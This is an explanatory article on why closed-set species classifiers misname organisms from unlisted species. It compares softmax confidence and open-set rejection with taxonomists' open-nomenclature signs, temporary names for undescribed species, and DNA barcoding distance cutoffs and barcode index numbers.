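# Species identifiers and unlisted species: what taxonomic practice suggests about when AI classifiers should abstain

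## Why a species classifier gives every organism a known name

An automated species identifier is a program that names an organism, usually from a photograph but sometimes from a sound recording or a stretch of DNA. Naturalists use these programs in phone apps, and ecologists run them on pictures from camera traps and light traps. Most are closed-set classifiers, which always assign one of the labels in their training data. If an organism belongs to an unlisted species, one absent from those labels, a closed-set classifier still gives it a species name, which is necessarily wrong.

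Some unlisted species are undescribed, meaning they have no formally published scientific name. Many others have had names for two centuries and are missing only because too few photographs exist or because the developer built the classifier for another region. In both cases, the classifier lacks the right label. A taxonomist with a puzzling specimen can stop at genus or family, mark the doubt using open nomenclature, such as cf. or indet., and keep the specimen for later study. An ordinary classifier has no equivalent option because of the arithmetic in its last step.

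### From image to name

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A neural network transforms that grid layer by layer into a shorter list of numbers, called features, which summarise shape, colour and texture. ResNet-50, a network common in species recognition, produces 2,048 features. The final layer holds one set of weights for each listed species. For each species, it multiplies every feature by the matching weight and adds the products to get a score, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative.

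The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. For n listed species with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of species i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing each term by the total gives shares that add up to one. The total includes only the listed species, so no share is left for "some other species". The program then reports the species with the largest share.

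Developers usually train a species classifier with cross-entropy, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. Every training photograph has its correct label on the list, so the training data include no examples whose correct answer is "none of these". Softmax also makes the probabilities of the listed species add up to 100%. With three listed species, a classifier that is as uncertain as possible gives each one 33.3%, which leaves no probability for an unlisted species.

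Like softmax, a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, gives the listed species probabilities that sum to one. If a model instead calculates a separate yes-or-no probability for each species, the probabilities need not sum to one. They can all be low at once, but they may not be for an organism whose species is unlisted.

### What 97.6% means

Suppose a classifier lists three British moths: the scarlet tiger, the garden tiger and the cinnabar. Someone photographs a Jersey tiger, which is not on the list. The network produces logits of 6 for the scarlet tiger, 2 for the garden tiger and 1 for the cinnabar. The exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, with a total of 413.5. Dividing each by the total gives 97.6% for the scarlet tiger, 1.8% for the garden tiger and 0.7% for the cinnabar (the percentages add up to 100.1% because of rounding). The program misidentifies the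 Jersey tiger as a scarlet tiger, with a score of 97.6%.

The 97.6% figure is still useful for comparing the listed species. The model gives the scarlet tiger exp(6 − 2), or about 55, times the probability of the garden tiger. If the moth were certainly one of the three listed species, and if the model's probabilities matched its actual success rate, 97.6% would be a fair estimate of the chance that the name is right.

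The softmax score of 97.6% estimates the chance that the moth is a scarlet tiger, assuming it belongs to one of the three listed species. The full probability that the photograph shows a scarlet tiger is this score multiplied by the chance that the moth belongs to any listed species, which softmax does not estimate. If half the moths that look like this one belong to listed species, the full probability is about 49%. If none do, it is zero, but the screen still shows 97.6%.

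Subtracting 10 from every logit in the example gives −4, −8 and −9 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An image that matches all three species badly can therefore get the same 97.6% as one that matches the scarlet tiger well. Some of the rejection scores that researchers use to detect unlisted species are designed to recover the lost information about the overall size of the logits. The probabilities also depend on which species are listed. If the Jersey tiger were added to the original example with a logit of 8, the scarlet tiger would drop from 97.6% to 11.9%. A real developer would have to retrain the model to add a species, which would shift all the logits somewhat, but the original confidence still depended on which other species were on the list.

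### How much is missing from the list

*Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a test collection of moth images for studying how classifiers handle unlisted species, gives three reasons to expect that a classifier will meet such species often. First, most species have no name yet. The paper cites an earlier estimate that 86% of land species and 91% of marine species remain undescribed. Second, many named species have no data. The Catalogue of Life, a global checklist, holds over 2 million species, and only 65% of them have a record in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which pools records from many platforms. That leaves at least 700,000 named species without a record, and a record need not include a photograph. Third, developers often train a model on a regional checklist, which leaves out well-documented species that live elsewhere.

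The moth lists in Open-Insect show how much the regional problem varies. The Western European list has 2,603 species, while the Central American list has 636. Chen and colleagues found 1,724 more moth species with at least one record in Central America or just beyond its borders. They also collected 197 images on Barro Colorado Island in Panama that show 133 unlisted species, 59 of them probably undescribed. A classifier for that island would thus receive images of both described and undescribed unlisted species from the same trap.

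Even a very large list covers little of this. iNaturalist is a nonprofit website and app where people post photographs of wild organisms and a computer model suggests names. The model included 112,613 taxa on 7 January 2026, more than double the 55,000 of 2022, according to the iNaturalist blog post *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (loarie, 2026). Most of the taxa are species, and the rest are genera, families and other groups. iNaturalist announced a version with over 1,300 new taxa in May (iNaturalist, 2026) and released another version in July (iNaturalist, 2026). The January total is less than 6% of the number of species in the Catalogue of Life, and about a fifth of the more than 550,000 species that people have documented on iNaturalist itself (iNaturalist, *A Community for Naturalists*).

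The model covers fewer species than the site because a species needs enough photographs and observations to be included. According to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*, the minimum is 100 photographs and 60 observations, and the training set includes no more than five photographs from any one observation. Where no species in a genus or family qualifies, iNaturalist may train the model on the genus or family instead.

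These percentages are shares of species, so they don't measure a user's risk of photographing an unlisted one. The entry requirement selects the species that people photograph most, so a picture of a common garden bird almost certainly shows a listed species, even though most of the world's species are unlisted. The risk is concentrated in places and groups with many species and few observers, such as tropical insects, where new records would also be most valuable.

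### Eight unlisted wildflowers

A study of seeds shows what happens when many specimens belong to unlisted species. Suppliers often sell native wildflower seed for habitat restoration in mixtures, and a buyer may want to check the contents. For *Integrating machine learning, deep learning, and image analysis for seed species classification*, Ashworth, Barrett and colleagues (2026) bought seed of the ten wildflower species most often traded in the United Kingdom, from five suppliers. They scattered the seeds on an ordinary flatbed scanner and obtained images of 145,771 individual seeds. They trained more than 20 classifiers on 64 measured features of each seed's shape, texture and colour, and trained ResNet-50 on cut-out pictures of single seeds.

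The main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wild carrot, for example, precision is the share of seeds labelled wild carrot that really are wild carrot, and recall is the share of wild carrot seeds that get the label. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores across species. When all the seeds belonged to listed species, the best models came close to the maximum of 1. ResNet-50 reached 0.989 when a neural network called Cellpose had cut the seeds out of the images.

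Ashworth and colleagues then added eight species that were absent from every model's training data: cornflower, viper's bugloss, corn marigold, black medick, ribwort plantain, cowslip, yellow rattle and red campion. They created datasets of mock seed mixes, half from listed species and half from these eight. Without a threshold (a minimum probability for giving a name), the models assigned every unlisted seed to a listed species. F1 fell for every model and every listed species.

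Requiring a classifier to give every seed a listed name forces a large loss in precision when many of the seeds are unlisted. Suppose a model names every listed seed correctly, and an equal number of unlisted seeds are spread over the listed names so that each name covers as many wrong seeds as right ones. Recall stays at 1, but precision drops to 0.5 and F1 drops to 0.67. If the unlisted seeds are instead concentrated under one or two names, the scores for those names fall further and the scores for the others fall less. Getting better at telling the listed species apart can't recover this loss, because the model already does that perfectly.

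Ashworth and colleagues next set a threshold for each model. Scores improved across the board, but very unevenly, and the ranking of the models changed:

| Model | Input | Macro-F1, listed species only | Macro-F1, half the seeds unlisted, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cellpose cut-outs | 0.989 | 0.647 |
| FastAI neural network | measurements | 0.970 | 0.855 |
| Multilayer perceptron | measurements | 0.960 | 0.708 |
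| XGBoost | measurements | 0.958 | 0.807 |
| Random forest | measurements | 0.942 | 0.908 |

The ResNet-50 result shows in practice the problem illustrated by the 97.6% moth. Even at a threshold of 0.99, the one used for its score in the table, the network gave most of the unlisted seeds a listed name. Its identifications of some species it had recognised easily, such as common sorrel, became unreliable when unlisted species were added. The random forest did worse than the other four models on listed species, but with a threshold of 0.8 it did better than them when unlisted species were included. Ashworth and colleagues attribute this to averaging over trees, which gives steadier probabilities.

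This comparison is not enough to conclude that random forests reject unlisted species better than neural networks in general. The random forest used measurements and ResNet-50 used images, so they differed in both model and input, and the FastAI network did fairly well on the same measurements as the forest. Ashworth and colleagues suspect that the weakness may be specific to single-seed images. They also chose the thresholds using mock mixes that contained the eight unlisted species, so the scores are probably higher than a buyer would get with a real bag of seed, where the unlisted species are not known in advance.

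### Terms for unfamiliar inputs and for refusing them

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The difference can be a semantic shift, where the set of classes changes, as when an Australian moth establishes itself in England or a beetle lands on the sheet of a moth trap. It can also be a covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as when an ecologist replaces the trap's camera and the familiar moths come out bluer and sharper.

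The seed study contains both kinds of shift. Ashworth and colleagues left one supplier out of training and tested on that supplier's seeds, so the species were the same but the stock was new, which is a covariate shift. The multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, scored about 0.93 to 0.94, against 0.960 with all suppliers pooled. Adding the eight unlisted species, a semantic shift, cut the score to 0.708 even with a threshold. The two shifts often occur together in the field, so a system that flags a moth as unfamiliar may be responding to an unfamiliar camera. To limit this confusion in their tests, Chen and colleagues took their images of unlisted moths from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which also supplied the images of listed moths.

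Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from listed classes correctly while detecting inputs from unlisted ones. If a moth classifier's list includes the scarlet tiger but not the Jersey tiger, it should name the first and flag the second. It has to do both, because a system that flags every moth detects every unlisted species but identifies none of the listed ones. Chen and colleagues note that most recent work on out-of-distribution detection concerns semantic shift, in which inputs come from new classes, and so addresses the same problem.

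Abstention means withholding an answer, or withholding its most specific part. Given a Jersey tiger, a system could return no name, or it could return only "tiger moth". Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Ashworth and colleagues counted a seed image as covered if it received a species name, so a closed-set classifier without a threshold has 100% coverage.

The true positive rate is the share of unlisted inputs that the system flags as unlisted, and the false positive rate is the share of listed inputs that it flags by mistake. For example, if a system receives 500 moth photographs, 400 of listed species and 100 of unlisted ones, and flags 60 of the unlisted moths and 20 of the listed ones, its true positive rate is 60% and its false positive rate is 5%. It names the other 420 moths, so its coverage is 84%. At least 40 of those names, or about one in ten, are wrong because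 the moths belong to unlisted species.

In a tropical forest where 400 of the 500 moths are unlisted, the same system would flag 240 unlisted moths and 5 listed ones if both rates held, and it would name the other 255. At least 160 of those names, or about 63%, would be wrong. To judge how far to trust a name, a user therefore needs to know how common unlisted species are at the site as well as the two rates.

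Both rates depend on the threshold, since a stricter one rejects more unlisted moths but also more listed ones. To compare methods without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the chance that a random unlisted input gets a higher rejection score than a random listed one, with ties counting half. Suppose three unlisted moths have rejection scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two listed moths have 0.5 and 0.2. The unlisted moth scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Even a high AUROC does not show where an ecologist should set the threshold, and it does not measure whether the listed moths are named correctly.

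## How taxonomists leave a specimen unidentified

Taxonomists can use the signs of open nomenclature to record why they left an identification incomplete, whereas a rejection score reduces a classifier's uncertainty to a single number. Palaeontologists developed most of the system because fossils are often incomplete, and zoologists adopted it without official rules. The International Code of Zoological Nomenclature, which governs the formal names of animals, does not cover the signs because they are not part of a name.

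*Open Nomenclature in the biodiversity era* (Sigovini, Keppel and Tagliapietra, 2016) collected the meanings zoologists had attached to each sign and proposed a single meaning for each. Its advice is mainly for people examining a physical specimen. *Recommendations for the Standardisation of Open Taxonomic Nomenclature for Image-Based Identifications* (Horton and colleagues, 2021) adapted that advice for photographs, mostly from the deep sea. An animal in a photograph may be lying on the feature that would identify it, the water may be cloudy, or the camera may be too far away. Often the species has no name yet, since estimates of the share of deep-sea species that are new to science run from 35% to 95%.

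When Horton and colleagues applied the earlier flowchart to deep-sea images, they often became less sure which sign to use. They drew up a simpler flowchart and refined it in trials with taxonomists and with image annotators of varying experience, but they do not report how often two people chose the same sign.

### Where to stop, and why

Zoologists group species into genera, genera into families, and so on up through orders, classes and phyla. Under the scheme of Horton and colleagues, someone identifying an animal from a photograph works down through these ranks, stops at the last one they are certain of, and enters that group as the animal's name. They then add a sign showing why they stopped.

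| Sign | What the identifier means by it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| indet. (*indeterminabilis*) | The features needed to go further are missing or out of sight | *Calamocrinus* sp. indet. |
| stet. (*stetit*, "it stayed") | I stopped here, by choice or for lack of time, expertise or literature | Ostracoda stet. |
| inc. (*incerta*) | The features are visible, but I am still not certain | *Hydrolagus trolli* sp. inc. |
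| cf. (*confer*, "compare") | Probably this species, but someone needs to compare it with reference material | *Bathystylodactylus* cf. *echinus* |
| aff. (*affinis*) | Close to this species but distinct from it, and possibly new | *Pourtalesia* aff. *alcocki* |
| a unique code | A confirmed undescribed species | *Eurythenes* sp. DISCOLL.PAP.JC165.674 |

Annotators use indet. when nobody, however expert, could identify a specimen further from the same photograph, and stet. when somebody might be able to. An annotator might write "Ostracoda stet." after recognizing some small crustaceans as ostracods and not trying to identify them further, or after trying hard and running out of time or expertise. Because stet. covers both cases, Horton and colleagues want the annotator to add the reason, such as "no experience in identifying this taxon". A project can then collect its stet. records and send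 them to a specialist. Sending the indet. records too would waste the specialist's time unless better images have become available.

Choosing indet. correctly takes some expertise. The identifier has to know which features separate the candidates and see that the photograph does not show them. A beginner may be unable to tell whether a photograph is too poor for anyone to identify the animal or whether a specialist could do it. Horton and colleagues therefore give separate examples of how an annotator and an expert might record the same animal.

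The rank before inc. shows where the doubt begins. *Chimaera* gen. inc. means that the genus is uncertain, while *Hydrolagus trolli* sp. inc. means that only the species is uncertain.

Cf. and aff. have been used less consistently. Sigovini and colleagues use cf. when most of the diagnostic features match a known species and some are unclear, and aff. when the specimen resembles a known species but clearly differs from it, so cf. is closer to a positive identification. But they found one earlier author who ranked the terms the other way round and another who treated them as synonyms. A reader therefore cannot rank old records by certainty without knowing what each writer meant by the terms.

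For photographs, Horton and colleagues advise against cf. in most cases. If the identifier cannot make out the deciding features of a sea lily that looks like *Calamocrinus diomedae*, they recommend naming only the genus, as *Calamocrinus* sp. indet., and mentioning the likely species in the remarks. They accept cf. in its literal sense of "compare", as with *Bathystylodactylus* cf. *echinus*, a shrimp for which the researchers had a specimen and consulted a specialist but still needed more material for comparison. The advice is not quite consistent, because it also allows *Calamocrinus diomedae* sp. inc. for the sea lily, although inc. is supposed to be used when the features are visible.

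### A shrimp at 3,397 metres

In 2015 the exploration vessel *Nautilus* sent a remotely operated vehicle down to seamounts and lava flows around the Galapagos Islands. *Arthropoda; Crustacea; Decapoda of deep-sea volcanic habitats of the Galapagos Marine Reserve* (Arnés-Urgellés, Buglass and colleagues, 2020) describes how animals in the video were identified. Five non-expert analysts went through the video in two-hour segments and captured images of animals that looked larger than 3 cm. They sent taxonomists only the images detailed enough to identify an animal beyond phylum. The taxonomists looked up which species earlier researchers had reported near the islands, and compared the images with specimens, illustrations and published descriptions. They distinguished 32 morphospecies, groups of similar-looking animals that they provisionally treated as species. Even after the analysts' screening,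 only 13 of these got a confirmed species name.

One animal without a species name was a shrimp swimming above a lava flow at a depth of 3,397 metres. Mary Wicksten, a crustacean specialist at Texas A&M University, placed it in Penaeoidea, a superfamily (a rank between order and family). The shrimp had a short, toothed rostrum (the spike between the eyes) and long swimming legs, and it could belong to the family Benthesicymidae or perhaps the Aristeidae. Its eyes looked white, which would favour the Benthesicymidae, but the white might have been a reflection from the vehicle's strobe light.

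On the flowchart, the last certain group is Penaeoidea. The photograph does not reliably show a feature that would narrow the identification further, so the sign is indet., and it applies from the family down. The result goes into a database in Darwin Core, a standard format for sharing biodiversity records that has separate fields for the name, the sign and any comments. The published entry for the shrimp is below, next to one for a squat lobster from the same expedition.

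| Darwin Core field | Shrimp, 3,397 m | Squat lobster, 419 m |
|---|---|---|
| scientificName | Penaeoidea | *Janetogalathea* |
| identificationQualifier | Penaeoidea fam. indet. | *Janetogalathea californiensis* sp. inc. |
| identificationRemarks | ID from imagery only | ID from imagery only |

A program that reads only the first field still gets a correct but vague name. The third field is less useful than it could be, because its text, "ID from imagery only", applies to most of the inventory. Horton and colleagues recommend using this field to record why the identification stopped, but the doubt about the strobe light is in the notes that Arnés-Urgellés and colleagues printed below the entry.

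The squat lobster's features were easier to see, and it looks much like *J. californiensis*, the only known species in its genus. But the fingers of its claws are slender and have no spines, unlike those in earlier descriptions, and nobody had recorded the species further south than the Gulf of California. It may be a variant of *J. californiensis* or something undescribed, so the entry gives only the genus as the scientific name and marks *californiensis* as a possibility.

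Four other squat lobsters, of the genus *Munidopsis*, were too far from the camera for the taxonomists to see their antennae or the spines on the front of the shell. Their claws, colour and leg length still showed that they were four different species, and the inventory lists them as *Munidopsis* sp. indet. 1 to 4. An ecologist counting the species on a seamount can use those entries. If a classifier had flagged all four as unlisted, the ecologist would not know whether they were one species or four.

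### The trouble with a bare "sp."

Many records end in "sp." with nothing after it. *Brisinga* sp., for example, is a starfish of the genus *Brisinga* whose species the identifier did not establish. According to Sigovini and colleagues, zoologists have used "sp." for undescribed species, for specimens that no available key covers, for damaged specimens and for specimens that nobody tried to identify. The label therefore doesn't distinguish an undescribed species, which deserves a taxonomist's attention, from a damaged specimen, which may never be worth that attention. For this reason, Horton and colleagues discourage using "sp." alone and recommend adding "indet." or "stet." after it. They recommend the same for labels at higher ranks, such as "Zoarcidae gen. sp." for an eelpout of unknown genus.

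Neither sign suits a confirmed undescribed species, because the features are visible and the identifier has finished the identification and found that no name exists. For such species, Horton and colleagues recommend a unique code. The one in *Eurythenes* sp. DISCOLL.PAP.JC165.674 starts with abbreviations for the Discovery Collections in Southampton, which hold the specimen, and for the Porcupine Abyssal Plain, where it came from. For a photograph, the code can combine the expedition, the dive number and the time. Sigovini and colleagues had accepted simple labels such as "sp. 1" or "sp. A" if they were followed by a reference to the author and year or to a specimen. Horton and colleagues reject these labels because two projects can each have a *Eurythenes* sp. A, and the two may then appear as one species in a merged database.

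One species can also end up under several codes. *Tackling temporary names* (Horton, Rabone and colleagues, 2025) discusses a species checklist for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico where prospectors are exploring for metal-rich nodules. Of the 5,578 species on the checklist, 5,142 (92%) had only temporary names. The compilers also found that 14% of the names they gathered were duplicates, because different databases had given slightly different codes to the same species. Leaving the duplicates in would have considerably inflated the region's species count.

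Horton, Rabone and colleagues divide temporary names into two types. A Type 1 name is for a species that someone has distinguished from others without establishing whether it already has a formal name. A Type 2 name is for a species that a taxonomic study has confirmed as undescribed, or that belongs to a group of near-identical species that taxonomists have not yet resolved. For the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, they could not determine how many names were of each type because too few records gave the reason for the temporary name.

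A classifier's flag that a moth is unlisted justifies at most a Type 1 name, since the moth may already have a formal name. A Type 2 name can enter the World Register of Marine Species (WoRMS) only if a peer-reviewed paper shows that the species differs from every described species in its genus, or that it is a distinct lineage in an unresolved group. The evidence must come from at least two independent sources, such as anatomy and a DNA marker, and the researchers must designate a specimen to represent the species.

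### Keeping the evidence

A voucher is a specimen that a museum or laboratory keeps so that other people can check an identification. A later taxonomist can turn it over, dissect it, take DNA from it or compare it with type specimens, the specimens that fix what each formal name refers to. A stored photograph allows some of these checks, but only on the features it shows.

The Galapagos expedition collected 90 specimens and sent them to experts around the world. *Characterization of deep-sea benthic invertebrate megafauna of the Galapagos Islands* reports that the experts found 30 undescribed taxa among them, including members of five new genera. In 2019 Keiji Baba and Mary Wicksten described one specimen, a squat lobster that the vehicle picked up at 1,049 metres, as *Heteroptychus nautilus*, and it became the type specimen for that name. They also described a second new squat lobster from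 the expedition, *Eumunida subsolanus*, and Arnés-Urgellés and colleagues could then use this second name for four sightings for which they had only images. Those four records still give 2017 as the date of identification, two years before the name existed, so they don't show when someone added it.

Four years from collection to name is quick. Taxonomists describe an average of 2,332 new marine species a year, but often long after discovery. Horton, Rabone and colleagues cite two estimates of the usual delay between discovery and formal description, 13.5 years and 21 years. These figures leave out specimens that are still waiting, because the delay can't be measured until someone describes the species. If someone sets aside an observation today as "probably new", it may have to stay findable for decades, along with its image or specimen and the reason for the doubt.

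Some temporary names turn out to belong to species that already have formal ones. Researchers working on the Porcupine Abyssal Plain distinguished two species of *Eurythenes*, a genus of deep-sea crustaceans, as A and B. DNA barcoding compares a short stretch of DNA with a reference library, usually with a cutoff for how different two sequences may be. It showed that A was *Eurythenes maldoror*, described in 2015. B was undescribed and kept the same code in the published paper and in two DNA databases. Another team later used DNA to recognise it at a new locality. B now has a page in WoRMS. When somebody formally describes it, the editors will list the code as a synonym of the new name, so that the earlier records and sequences remain linked to the species.

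This works only if the signs and codes are kept. Sigovini and colleagues note that people who combine datasets usually delete them and merge the records at a safe rank. "*Corophium* sp." and "*Corophium* indet." then both become "*Corophium*". Merging prevents double counting, but if the first record was an undescribed species and the second a damaged specimen, nobody can tell from the merged data which one to look at again.

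### Identification keys and forced names

Taxonomists and ecologists do not always use these options. A good deal of routine identification relies on a key, a series of paired descriptions in which each choice leads either to another pair or to a name. A key covers a fixed list of species, just as a closed-set classifier does. Take the three listed moths from the earlier example and a simple key to them:

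1. Forewing with red markings: cinnabar. Forewing without red markings: go to 2.
2. Forewing brown with a white network: garden tiger. Forewing blackish with pale markings: scarlet tiger.

The Jersey tiger has a blackish forewing with cream stripes. Someone who follows the key correctly at every step will call it a scarlet tiger, the same mistake the classifier made. The key does not require any further check, but a careful user who compares the moth with a full description or a good picture of the scarlet tiger will see that the scarlet tiger has pale spots instead of stripes, and will reject the name.

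Sigovini and colleagues note that an identification can be uncertain because the species is missing from the key. They add that the specimen may then belong to a non-native species or one unknown to science. If the user picks a name from the key anyway, the record hides a possible invasion or discovery under the name of a familiar local animal.

The squat lobster at 419 metres could easily have been given a species name this way. Its genus contains one known species, so a key that led to *Janetogalathea* would have left *J. californiensis* as the only option. The taxonomists withheld that name because they compared the claws with published descriptions and the location with the known range.

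Studies of collections show that wrong names are common, but they don't show how many result from incomplete keys. Greeff, Caspers and colleagues (2022), in *Sharing taxonomic expertise between natural history collections using image recognition*, cite two such studies. One examined 4,500 specimens of African gingers from 40 herbaria in 21 countries and found wrong names on 58% of them. The other found inaccurate taxonomic information in more than 23% of the records of Auchenipteridae, a family of South American catfishes, in two online databases. The catfish figure includes outdated names as well as misidentifications, so some names may have been correct when they were assigned. Each study covers a single family, and the rates may not hold for other groups. Still, a developer who trains a classifier on museum labels should not assume they are correct.

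The cause of a wrong name is often impossible to trace. Greeff and colleagues point out that identifiers range from novices to world specialists, and that many specimens have no label saying who identified them. Software can automatically save its version, the probability it gave and the list of species it could choose from. The probability has the same weakness as the 97.6% given for the moth, but the list is valuable because a later reader can check whether the correct species was on it. Similarly, Sigovini and colleagues suggest that human identifiers cite the key they used when authors disagree about what a species includes.

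### How far practice follows the advice

Horton and colleagues examined how data providers had filled in the relevant fields in the Ocean Biodiversity Information System (OBIS), a global database of marine records. In 1,048,576 records from 499 datasets, they found 4,315 different values in identificationQualifier and only 411 in identificationRemarks. They concluded that providers had made little attempt to standardise their entries and rarely used the remarks to explain them. The number of records is exactly the maximum number of rows in an Excel worksheet, so the data may have been cut off and the true counts could be higher.

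Some of the 4,315 values are not evidence of disorder. Horton and colleagues recommend a separate code for every undescribed species, and each code adds a value. Repeating the animal's name in the qualifier field, as in the Galapagos entries, also adds values: "Penaeoidea fam. indet." and "*Sternostylus* sp. indet." count as two, although both use the sign "indet." A better measure would count the different signs people use for the same reason, but the published totals do not count these separately.

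According to Horton, Rabone and colleagues, 182 (42%) of the 438 names that WoRMS listed as temporary in April 2023 had the wrong status. Many of the names on the list belonged to validly described species and genera. The editors have since corrected the errors.

Guidance for people who prepare data now includes these recommendations. OBIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells data providers to follow Horton and colleagues by adding stet. or indet. to "sp.", using a unique code for an undescribed species, and avoiding labels such as "sp. 1". *Introduction to Darwin Core*, training material from the US Integrated Ocean Observing System (IOOS), teaches people to move cf. and aff. out of the name field and into identificationQualifier. Despite this guidance, Horton, Rabone and colleagues still found in 2025 that there was no consistent, widely accepted way of referring to unidentified or undescribed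 species.

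## Numerical cutoffs in DNA identification

Taxonomists use judgement to decide when to stop at "indet." or "cf.", whereas DNA barcoding often uses a numerical cutoff. The reference library takes the place of the classifier's list, so an unlisted species is one with no sequence in the library.

### From a specimen to a distance

For an animal, DNA barcoding usually works as follows:

1. A laboratory extracts DNA from a piece of tissue, such as a moth's leg.
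2. It copies and reads part of the gene for cytochrome c oxidase I (COI), which animals carry in their mitochondria. This stretch, the barcode, is about 650 bases long, and each base is A, C, G or T.
3. A program aligns the barcode with those in the library and finds the share of positions at which each pair differs. This share is the distance.
4. The program picks the library sequence with the smallest distance.
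5. If that distance is within the cutoff, the specimen gets the species name of the nearest sequence. If not, it gets no species name.

Biologists call the procedure "best close match". Without the fifth step, it is called "best match" and names every specimen, as a closed-set classifier does. *Prospects and challenges of implementing DNA metabarcoding for high-throughput insect surveillance* describes the worst outcome, in which a harmless insect that nobody has sequenced gets the name of a known pest because the pest is its closest match in the library.

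*Comparative performances of DNA barcoding across insect orders* found that best match misnamed at most 5.2% of insects whose species were in the library, but this figure excludes the roughly 98% of insect species that had no barcode at the time. Libraries have since grown, and the largest, the Barcode of Life Data System (BOLD), held over 14 million barcodes from more than a million species in September 2023, according to *PROTAX-GPU* (Li, Ratnasingham and colleagues, 2024). Coverage is still poor for many groups, and current libraries are of little help in identifying soil animals (*Most soil and litter arthropods are unidentifiable*).

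A common length for the COI barcode is 658 bases. At that length, the usual percentages come to only a few bases:

| Cutoff | Percentage of 658 bases | Most differences that still give a name |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 6 |
| 1.5% | 9.9 | 9 |
| 2.2% | 14.5 | 14 |
| 3% | 19.7 | 19 |

Suppose a moth's barcode differs from its nearest match at 12 positions, a distance of 1.8%. With a cutoff of 1% or 1.5%, the moth gets no species name, but with 2.2% it gets the name of its nearest match. The measure is coarser for short sequences. In a fragment of 100 bases, a single difference or reading error amounts to 1%.

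### Where the cutoffs come from

*Mind the gap!*, a study of ants in the southern Atlantic Forest, gives 1% as BOLD's threshold. Chen and colleagues describe 1.5% as a common cutoff for telling similar sibling species apart and used it to judge which of their Panama moths were probably new.

The 2.2% figure comes from *A DNA-Based Registry for All Animal Species* (Ratnasingham and Hebert, 2013). Ratnasingham and Hebert grouped eight sets of barcodes from named birds, fishes, bees, moths and butterflies at every cutoff from 0.1% to 6.0%, in steps of 0.1%. At each step they counted the species whose specimens all fell into one group containing no other species. The best cutoff ranged from 0.7% for North American birds to 1.8% for Bavarian moths, and the count dropped steeply on either side of it. They adopted 2.2%, the upper 99% confidence limit for the eight best values.

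The 2.2% cutoff is therefore too high for all eight groups. Ratnasingham and Hebert accepted this because they use the cutoff only in the first stage of a longer procedure. The procedure sorts BOLD's sequences into clusters, whether or not the specimens have names, and gives each cluster a code called a Barcode Index Number (BIN).

In the first stage, a program joins any two sequences that differ by less than 2.2%. This can form chains. If A is 2% from B and B is 2% from C, all three end up together even if A and C differ by 4%. In the second stage, the program looks for divisions inside the clusters by linking similar sequences into a network and simulating random walks along the links. A walk seldom crosses from one dense group to another through a sparse region, so sparse regions mark possible boundaries. The program does this at eight settings, from coarse to fine, and keeps the result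 in which sequences are closest to their own cluster relative to the nearest other cluster.

The second stage can separate species that a fixed 2.2% cutoff would merge. The monarch butterfly differs from its nearest relative, *Danaus cleophile*, by 1.88%, or about 12 bases, but the two have different BINs because there is a clear break between them. Across the eight datasets, 89.2% of species matched exactly one BIN, 7.9% shared a BIN with another species, 2.7% were split across several BINs, and 0.3% showed both problems. These figures are probably optimistic, since Ratnasingham and Hebert used the same datasets to choose the 2.2%. A laboratory that uses 2.2% as a cutoff without the second stage will probably misidentify more specimens as a close relative.

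A BIN works much like the unique codes that marine taxonomists give to undescribed species, since later specimens can join it before anyone publishes a name. According to *Barcoding Megadiversity*, a survey of Neotropical arthropods, a sequence needs more than 500 bases of the barcode region to start a new BIN, but more than 300 are enough to join an existing one. BINs are less stable than a museum's specimen code, however, because BOLD can split or merge them in response to new sequences.

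Cutoffs also exist for higher ranks. *Biodiversity inventories in high gear*, a survey of a temperate nature reserve, gave specimens that founded new BINs a genus name if their sequences differed from a match by less than 5%, and a family name if they differed by less than 15%. These cutoffs allow up to 32 and 98 differences, respectively, in 658 bases. The sequence also had to fall inside a branch of the tree made up of BINs from that genus or family.

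### The barcode gap

A single cutoff works perfectly only if the largest distance within any species is smaller than the smallest distance between two species. Biologists call the space between these two ranges the barcode gap. Errors come from the extremes of the ranges, so average distances can make the gap look wider than it is. For moths and butterflies, Li and colleagues cite averages of 0.25% within a species and 6.8% between species of the same genus, or about 2 bases versus 45.

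Meyer and Paulay (2005), in *DNA Barcoding*, looked at the extremes of DNA difference in cowries, a family of marine snails. They had barcodes from 2,026 animals, covering more than 93% of the recognised species, and deliberately sampled populations that were far apart. They used both DNA and anatomy to divide the animals into 263 lineages, then checked for two kinds of error. A cutoff splits a lineage if two of its members differ by more than the cutoff, so that one of them could be mistaken for a new species. It merges a lineage with its nearest relative if the two differ by less than the cutoff.

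| Cutoff | Cowrie lineages split | Cowrie lineages merged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11–20%, depending on how many animals per lineage | 8% |
| 3% | 2–3% | 16% |
| 4% | none | 21% |
| about 8% | none | 34% |

The two ranges overlap, so moving the cutoff to lower one error raises the other. The sum of the two errors was smallest, at 17%, with a cutoff of 2.6%. The last row uses an earlier proposal's cutoff of ten times the average variation within species, which would miss a third of the cowrie lineages.

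These are shares of lineages, so they don't give the chance of error for a random specimen. The split column is a worst case because it depends on the two most different animals in each lineage. But Meyer and Paulay defined the lineages partly by the same gene, which excludes young species whose barcodes have not yet separated. When they used traditional species instead, the best cutoff rose to 5% and the combined error to 33%.

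Overlap was smaller in two other groups of snails. In turbinids, with 30 lineages, the lowest combined error was 7%. In limpets, a cutoff of 1.7% produced no errors, but with only 12 lineages there were few chances for error.

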